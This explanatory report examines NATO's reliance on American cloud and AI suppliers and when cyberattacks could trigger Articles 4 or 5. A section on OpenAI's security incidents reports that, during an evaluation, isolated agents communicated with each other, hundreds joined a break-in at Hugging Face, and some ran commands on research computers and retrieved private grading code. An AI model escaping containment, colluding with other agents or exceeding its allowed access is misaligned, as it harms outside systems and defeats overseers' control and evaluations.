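Amazon's approval covers the lowest of NATO's four levels of classified information. NATO's security policy defines each level by the harm that unauthorized disclosure would cause.

| Level | Effect of unauthorized disclosure | Covered by Amazon's approval |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Restricted | Detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness | Yes |
| NATO Confidential | Damage to NATO | No |
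| NATO Secret | Grave damage | No |
| Cosmic Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | No |

A Restricted document might be a maintenance manual for a radio or the schedule of a routine exercise. A plan for defending Estonia would be classified much higher. Kelly (2026), in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*, describes the data as mission-critical, which can be true of a Restricted file. An army can't repair its radios without the manual, even though a leaked copy would do little harm.

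NATO members and their contractors may now handle Restricted information in any AWS Region in a member country. A Region is a group of data centers that Amazon runs as a unit. Kelly reports that 15 Regions qualify, seven of them in mainland Europe. Amazon's large Region in Ireland doesn't qualify because Ireland isn't in NATO.

A security authority must accredit a computer system before it can handle NATO's classified information. The system's owner normally documents who can access the data, how the system encrypts it, what the system records and how staff would respond to a break-in. The authority checks these protections, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews the system again when it changes. David Appel, who runs Amazon's public sector cloud business, called the approval the "culmination of a sustained, multi-year effort".

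The approval permits purchases but doesn't oblige any member to make them. It also doesn't make everything built on Amazon's cloud secure, because Amazon protects the buildings and the underlying machines, while customers remain responsible for their own programs and passwords. If the imaginary defense ministry moved its upload server there without fixing the missing check in its software, an intruder could still get in the same way.

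Amazon may also not have been the first provider approved. Kelly calls it the first "hyperscaler", a term for the few largest cloud companies, so a smaller provider could already have had similar approval. Tucker (2026), in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, calls it the first cloud provider of any kind approved for all members. Both descriptions can be true if smaller companies had approval only from individual countries.

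Stricter rules apply to information classified NATO Confidential or higher. Everyone with access needs a security clearance, and the equipment must be in a controlled area. Ordinary commercial data centers, which serve many kinds of customers, aren't designed for that. Amazon already runs isolated data centers for the U.S. government's secret and top secret information, so the obstacle isn't mainly technical.

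NATO could use similar isolated systems for its own secrets. In November 2025 Google announced a contract with NCIA to supply a NATO training and analysis center in Poland with a cloud that runs without any connection to the internet or to Google. The supplier can't switch off such a system remotely. NATO would still depend on the supplier for updates and spare parts, but losing them would affect the system more slowly.

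The same choice will arise with the planned transatlantic warfighting cloud. Battle plans and intelligence are often classified NATO Secret or above, so Amazon's present approval wouldn't cover all of it. The cloud also has to keep working when cables are cut and data centers are under attack. If NATO builds more of it as isolated copies in several countries, one company's failure would matter less, but each copy adds to the cost and has to be patched separately.

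### The case for American suppliers

NATO's members want the American models for their skill in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* (2026) reports that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI find and exploit flaws better than most human specialists, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. If NATO did without such models, attackers could still use their own. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first.

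The pace of repairs would still limit the benefit, but if a weaker European model missed the most dangerous flaws, someone else could find them.

A similar argument applies to the cloud. Military control of a building doesn't protect the servers inside from a missile. Around the time of Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved important government data to foreign clouds, including Amazon's, so the state could keep working if its own data centers were destroyed. A small ally with one government data center may be safer with copies in three countries, even though a private company owns the buildings.

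### Could the United States cut NATO off?

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and barred foreign nationals from using them. The order forced a worldwide shutdown of the models for 18 days, until the administration lifted the controls on June 30. The White House also restricted OpenAI's latest model at the time to a small group of approved American companies, The Next Web reports.

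These events are the best evidence that dependence is a practical problem. NATO isn't publicly known to have relied on Anthropic's models, and nothing suggests the order was aimed at allies. But NCIA's staff come from many countries, and most would count as foreign nationals under a similar order against OpenAI.

The harm from losing access to the models would depend on what staff were using them for. If NATO were searching for flaws and already had a ten-week backlog of repairs, losing the models for 18 days would do little harm, because technicians could keep working through the backlog. If analysts were tracing an intruder, even one day without the models could let the intruder reach another network.

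Losing a cloud provider would be worse for NATO than losing an AI model provider. NATO's staff could switch to a different model within days or weeks, once someone had approved it and adjusted the agents. Moving a large system out of Amazon's cloud can take months or years, because engineers often build it around services that work only there. Amazon could therefore become harder to leave than OpenAI, although the OpenAI arrangement has attracted more attention.

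Using several suppliers protects NATO less than it seems to if they are all American. If two models were each unavailable for 18 days a year, independently and at random, both would be unavailable on the same day less than once a year on average (18/365 × 18/365 × 365 ≈ 0.9). If one government order shut down both, NATO would lose both for the full 18 days. The events of June looked more like the second case, because the administration restricted two companies at about the same time.

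Washington seems unlikely to cut NATO off deliberately, since American troops also depend on the alliance's networks and an American general commands its operations. A State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend the Ankara summit in July partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models.

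An accidental or temporary cutoff is much more likely than a deliberate one. The June order affected friendly governments that it did not target, and The Next Web describes European allies as frustrated by the policy changes. Political disputes within the United States can also cut off a supplier. Earlier in 2026, President Trump directed the U.S. government to stop working with Anthropic after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models, according to DZRH. If NATO built its defenses around one company, a dispute like this could disrupt them even if NATO wasn't involved.

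Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a company to hand over data it controls even if the data are stored in Europe. Storing a ministry's files in Amazon's European Regions therefore doesn't put them beyond the reach of American authorities. The ministry can limit the risk by encrypting its files and keeping the keys itself, though this is harder when a program has to read the files in the cloud.

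### European alternatives and planning for disruption

The Next Web describes an alliance between two European firms, defense company Helsing and AI developer Mistral, as part of Europe's hedge against American control. NATO already has a European supplier of ordinary security products, the Slovak company ESET, which InternetUA lists as a partner alongside OpenAI, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. European companies such as France's OVHcloud also rent out computers and storage, but on a much smaller scale than Amazon.

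None of these is a full replacement yet. If a European model found two-thirds as many flaws as the best American one, using it alone would leave many for attackers to exploit. It would be more useful as a second model than that ratio suggests, because different models tend to find different flaws. NATO would find some extra flaws in normal times and have a working substitute during a shutdown.

An open-weight model would be the surest fallback. NATO could download it, run it on its own machines and keep using it whatever the developer or any government decided. NATO would have to buy enough hardware in advance, and the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. Even so, an older model would be far better than none during an attack, especially for routine work such as sorting alerts.

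NATO has responded publicly to concerns about dependence by saying it must plan for disruption. That was its message at the November conference with industry leaders, where Ellermann-Kingombe urged allies and companies to practice lending each other capacity.

This is a good response to a broken cable or a flooded data center, but a less convincing one to an export ban, because a company forbidden to serve foreigners can't lend them capacity either. For that case, NATO needs a supplier outside the United States or a system it can run alone, and it needs to test the substitute before a crisis. The organizers of next year's Cyber Coalition exercise could remove access to American models on the second morning and see how well the teams manage without them.

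The allies may find it hard to agree on a plan for doing without American AI, which would be an uncomfortable subject for an alliance whose strongest member is the United States. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said before the Ankara summit that members avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. NCIA can do some of the work more quietly by writing the right to leave into its contracts and testing a second model.

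### OpenAI's own security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. On November 16, the day before OpenAI announced its work for NATO, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

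Critics can fairly ask why NATO should trust a company that failed to contain its own agents. NATO may be sending OpenAI its code, its network settings and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Some of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, which suggests that the company's internal barriers were too weak. A skilled spy might be able to get past barriers that an agent could cross by accident.

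However, the break-in happened during a test of the company's agents, not in the service customers use. Changing suppliers wouldn't remove the problem, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models got into real outside systems during tests. The incident also shows how capable these agents are, and NATO has to expect attackers to use similar ones.

Giving up the best available models because of the July incident would probably leave NATO's networks less safe, but the incident is a good reason to demand more from OpenAI. NATO should insist on prompt notice of any security failure at the company, a short limit on how long OpenAI keeps the alliance's data, and the right to inspect its protections. NATO can also send the model only the data each task requires. It may already have secured these contract terms, but outsiders cannot confirm this unless OpenAI and NCIA publish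 them.

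## When a cyberattack calls for a collective NATO response

Only NATO's member governments can decide whether a cyberattack calls for a joint response. InternetUA reported that Ellermann-Kingombe said in early December that a large-scale cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be grounds for using Article 5, the treaty's collective defense clause. NATO officials had raised this possibility before. RT noted that they had "again" allowed for it, and in GZERO Media's *Russian cyber attack could trigger NATO's Article 5*, Mircea Geoană, then the alliance's deputy secretary general, made the same point about a "massive cyber attack".

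### What Articles 4 and 5 require

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, any member can call for consultations when it sees a threat to its territory, political independence or security. It doesn't have to show that it was attacked, and the consultations don't oblige the others to act. Poland used the article in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia used it the same month after Russian fighter jets did.

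Article 5 is much stronger. Members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on all, and each must help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary". That can include armed force, but each government chooses its own contribution, so after a cyberattack one ally might send technicians and another might impose sanctions.

The North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members have a seat, decides whether Article 5 applies. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* stresses that the decision is never automatic, because the allies must first consult and reach a consensus. A single government can therefore block it, but can't stop the victim from defending itself under international law or other allies from helping voluntarily.

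NATO first invoked Article 5 after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The Council announced the next day that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed three weeks later that it had, after American officials presented their evidence. The attacker therefore doesn't have to be a state, and the allies can promise support before they are sure who was responsible. NATO is not known to have invoked the article over a cyberattack.

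### How the policy developed

The allies first agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. In NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration*, they recognized that such an attack "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack" and left the Council to decide case by case whether to invoke the article. They also said NATO's basic duty in cyberdefense was to protect its own networks. An attack on a Canadian ministry could therefore lead to a collective response even though Canada is responsible for defending that ministry's network.

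Two years later in Warsaw, the allies recognized cyberspace as an operational domain (NATO, 2016). Security Affairs' *NATO Warsaw summit 2016, what about cyber security?* (2016) quotes their agreement that NATO must defend itself there "as effectively as it does in the air, on land, and at sea". This affected how commanders plan and train, but it didn't make Article 5 easier to invoke.

The most important change for AI-assisted attacks came in 2021, when the allies accepted in NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* that several cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, even if none would on its own. The combined activity had to be "significant", and even then it only "might, in certain circumstances" qualify. The allies also said that their response need not be limited to cyberspace.

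At their 2023 Vilnius summit, the allies said more plainly that a cumulative set of malicious activities "could reach the level of armed attack", according to The Record's *NATO allies' new cyber pledges to remain classified*. That November, then-Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the cyberdefense concept agreed at Vilnius meant giving the alliance's top commander the authority to respond when necessary, according to NATO.

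NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) lists "hybrid threats", a term that usually covers cyberattacks and sabotage, among the dangers the allies were adapting to. NATO also quoted Secretary General Mark Rutte as saying that the allies had reaffirmed their commitment to Article 5. Rutte's promise that an attack on one is an attack on all does not specify which cyberattacks count.

### Estonia in 2007

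In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that users couldn't reach them. *Cyber Deterrence in the Age of AI* lists the government, the media and the banks among the victims and describes the hackers as linked to Russia.

Estonia asked for technical help but didn't ask NATO to invoke Article 5. NATO and individual allies sent specialists. Estonia's defense minister said at the time that NATO did not yet regard cyberattacks as clearly military action. Estonia also couldn't prove that the Russian government had ordered the attacks, and the only person its courts convicted was a local student, who paid a fine. A year later, allied governments founded the cyberdefense center in Tallinn that now runs Crossed Swords.

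NATO has since acknowledged that attacks like these could lead allies to invoke Article 5 today, according to *Cyber attacks and Article 5* by Prucková, who worked in the Tallinn center's law branch. But a repeat on the same scale almost certainly wouldn't. In August 2022, after removing another Soviet monument, Estonia faced what its government called the most extensive cyberattacks since 2007. Officials said most people hardly noticed, because the country had become much better at withstanding such attacks.

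### Albania in 2022

Albania is a closer precedent for the 2026 breaches because intruders got inside its government's networks. On July 15, 2022, they encrypted files and wiped disks, forcing the government to shut down websites and online services. The government had recently moved most public services online, so the shutdown affected many people.

The FBI and CISA later found that hackers working for the Iranian state had entered the network about 14 months before the attack and had periodically copied email for around a year. Iran's apparent motive was that Albania shelters members of an exiled Iranian opposition group.

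Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran that September and expelled its embassy staff. The North Atlantic Council condemned the attack, offered support, and acknowledged statements by Albania and other allies blaming Iran. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and sent military specialists to help search Albanian networks. Days after Albania cut ties, another attack disrupted computers at its borders.

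Prime Minister Edi Rama later said that Albania had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. The case had much of what a request would need, including deliberate destruction, a member government as the victim, and a culprit that several allies had publicly named. But nobody is known to have died, and Albania restored its services. If this attack wasn't serious enough for Albania to ask, a breach in which intruders only copied files is very unlikely to qualify.

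### Why stealing data usually counts as espionage

International lawyers generally judge whether an act is an armed attack by its scale and effects, looking for deaths, injuries or serious destruction. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide that legal experts wrote at the invitation of the Tallinn center, puts intelligence gathering and data theft below that level. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the harm comes later, from how someone uses the copy.

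Governments also have a selfish reason to keep this distinction. NATO's larger members spy on other countries' networks, so if they called data theft an armed attack, their targets could claim a right to strike back. When China-linked hackers stole the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the U.S. government in 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

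NATO followed this approach in 2021, after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. According to NATO, the allies expressed solidarity with the victims and acknowledged that Canada, Britain and the United States had blamed China. The allies didn't jointly accuse China, because each member decides for itself whom to blame.

On the public evidence, none of the November 2026 breaches comes close to an armed attack. Further findings could change that:

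| Breach | Publicly known effect | What would bring it closer to an armed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's export permits | Compromised documents, a few days offline | Forged permits that put weapons in an enemy's hands before an assault |
| FBI crime database | Unknown | Altered warnings about dangerous suspects that got police officers killed |
| U.S. farm payments | Days offline | Destroyed records and a long breakdown in food production |
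| U.S. intelligence system | Exposed unclassified data | False information planted to hide preparations for war |

Even these findings wouldn't guarantee a response under Article 5, since the Council would still have to agree on who was responsible and whether the harm was serious enough.

A government can't assume that a breach is over once it knows which documents were stolen, because the hackers may still have access. In Albania, a break-in looked like ordinary espionage for about a year, and then the hackers used their access to destroy data. The same could happen in Canada or the United States if investigators missed an intruder. An ally could reasonably call for Article 4 consultations if it found that hackers had hidden access to a power grid or a military supply system, because its partners could still help prevent the damage.

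The Council doesn't appear to have issued a statement on the November breaches, and neither Canada nor the United States is publicly known to have asked for Article 4 consultations. On December 1, Carney warned about AI and called for international cooperation, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC 10 News San Diego. Anand had planned to raise collective responses with NATO's foreign ministers the next day, but no public account shows what, if anything, they agreed on.

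Article 4 consultations would be worth requesting, because Canada, Britain and the United States could compare evidence from their cases and might find that the same group was behind them. But the three countries could do much of this quietly through their intelligence agencies, and a formal meeting that ended without a result could make the alliance look weak.

### Many small attacks and one shared tool

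AI agents make the 2021 policy on cumulative attacks more relevant. In its statement on the attack, the Canadian government said these tools can "repeat multiple stages of an attack across many targets", according to Slashdot's *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026). A state could use them to do minor damage to hundreds of targets.

Suppose agents shut down 300 small water utilities in several allied countries for one day each, and each utility serves 5,000 people. No single shutdown would be a matter for NATO, but together they would leave 1.5 million people without water for a day, as many as an attack on one large city's supply. The cumulative policy lets the Council treat the 300 shutdowns like the attack on the city.

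But adding up the attacks makes sense only if the same attacker, or several working together, carried them out. The *Tallinn Manual* takes this view too. If 60 unrelated gangs had each shut down five utilities with the same free program, the public would suffer just as much, but the allies would face a crime wave with no single opponent to respond to.

Tools like Artex make it harder to tell these situations apart. Several uncertain attributions can add up to a strong case only if investigators have different evidence for each. Suppose they study ten break-ins and are 80 percent sure that the same state was behind each one. If the evidence in each case is independent, the chance that they are right about at least six is about 97 percent. If all ten conclusions rest on the same clue, such as the attackers' use of Artex, they are either all right or all wrong, and the chance stays at 80 percent.

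The agents may also do something their operator never ordered. If they spread from a ministry to a hospital and patients died, the Council would have to decide how far to hold a state responsible for damage it may not have intended. The deaths would be a strong reason for a severe response, but some allies might favor a milder one if they believed the spread was an accident.

Counting many thefts together as one armed attack is harder to justify than counting many shutdowns that way. A spy service that copies files from 50 ministries learns far more than one that copies them from one, but it is still gathering intelligence. The allies could decide that espionage on a vast scale threatens their security as much as sabotage does, but they would then have to explain why the same rule shouldn't apply to their own spies.

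In July 2026, the allies faced a campaign much closer to the kind the cumulative policy describes. France accused Russia's FSB security service of coordinating cyberattacks on at least ten European countries. Digi.no's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep* ("NATO condemns Russian cyberattacks") reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the aim was either to gather information or to sabotage operations, such as those of railways in Poland. France announced sanctions on nine people and four organizations, and several countries summoned Russia's ambassadors. In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), the allies blamed Russia directly and called its activities a threat to their security.

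The public response in that case was diplomatic, even though there were several victims, one accused state and alleged sabotage. The effects were probably too limited to justify anything stronger. If so, even a large campaign by one state will stay below the Article 5 threshold until it causes serious harm, however many break-ins AI makes possible.

AI also helps attackers mislead the public while the allies deliberate. In June, *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that combined cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation. FDD concluded that this combination makes a coordinated response harder. After a real blackout, for example, a fake video of an energy minister blaming a technical fault could give a hesitant government a reason to delay.

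The speed of the attacks is a smaller problem for Article 5 than it seems. Technicians can disconnect a server and a government can ask its allies for help without waiting for the Council. The decision to retaliate can usually wait days or weeks for better evidence, as it did in 2001.

### Should NATO say where the threshold is?

Stoltenberg said the threshold must stay "purposefully vague", Prucková reports. An opponent who knew the exact threshold could do anything just short of it. If NATO promised to respond to any power cut longer than 24 hours, an attacker could plan one for 20. In Breaking Defense's *NATO hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014), Sorin Ducaru, then a senior NATO official, likewise said there was no "predetermined threshold". The alliance had lived with such ambiguity for decades, according to the article.

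Keeping the threshold vague also leaves the allies free not to respond. A published threshold would put pressure on them to act every time someone crossed it, even if the evidence was poor or a response risked starting a war. If they then did nothing, opponents would doubt their other promises too.

*New NATO Cyber Defense Policy*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), criticized the 2014 policy as unclear on key issues, including the threshold for a collective response. An opponent who doesn't know the threshold might cross it by mistake, and the allies might discover during a crisis that they had never agreed on it.

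The allies' past restraint also weakens the case for vagueness. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide and crippled companies in NATO countries, according to *Cyber Deterrence in the Age of AI*, but the alliance did not invoke Article 5. After NotPetya, Albania and the Russian campaign of 2026, the threshold for a collective military response is less secret than NATO officials suggest. Opponents can make a fair guess that they would have to kill people or cause lasting destruction to provoke one.

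A reasonable compromise would be to leave the threshold for Article 5 open but promise a Council meeting within a day of any cyberattack that killed people or cut off power or water to a large population. This would commit the allies only to meet, so an attacker would learn little about how they might retaliate. In *Bridging the Gap*, Malek and Nelwan (2025), who work at the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, make similarly practical requests for clearer authority to act and crisis plans that allies have tested in exercises. Governments could keep the details of such plans secret. Because the Vilnius pledges are classified, allies may already have agreed on more than they have published.
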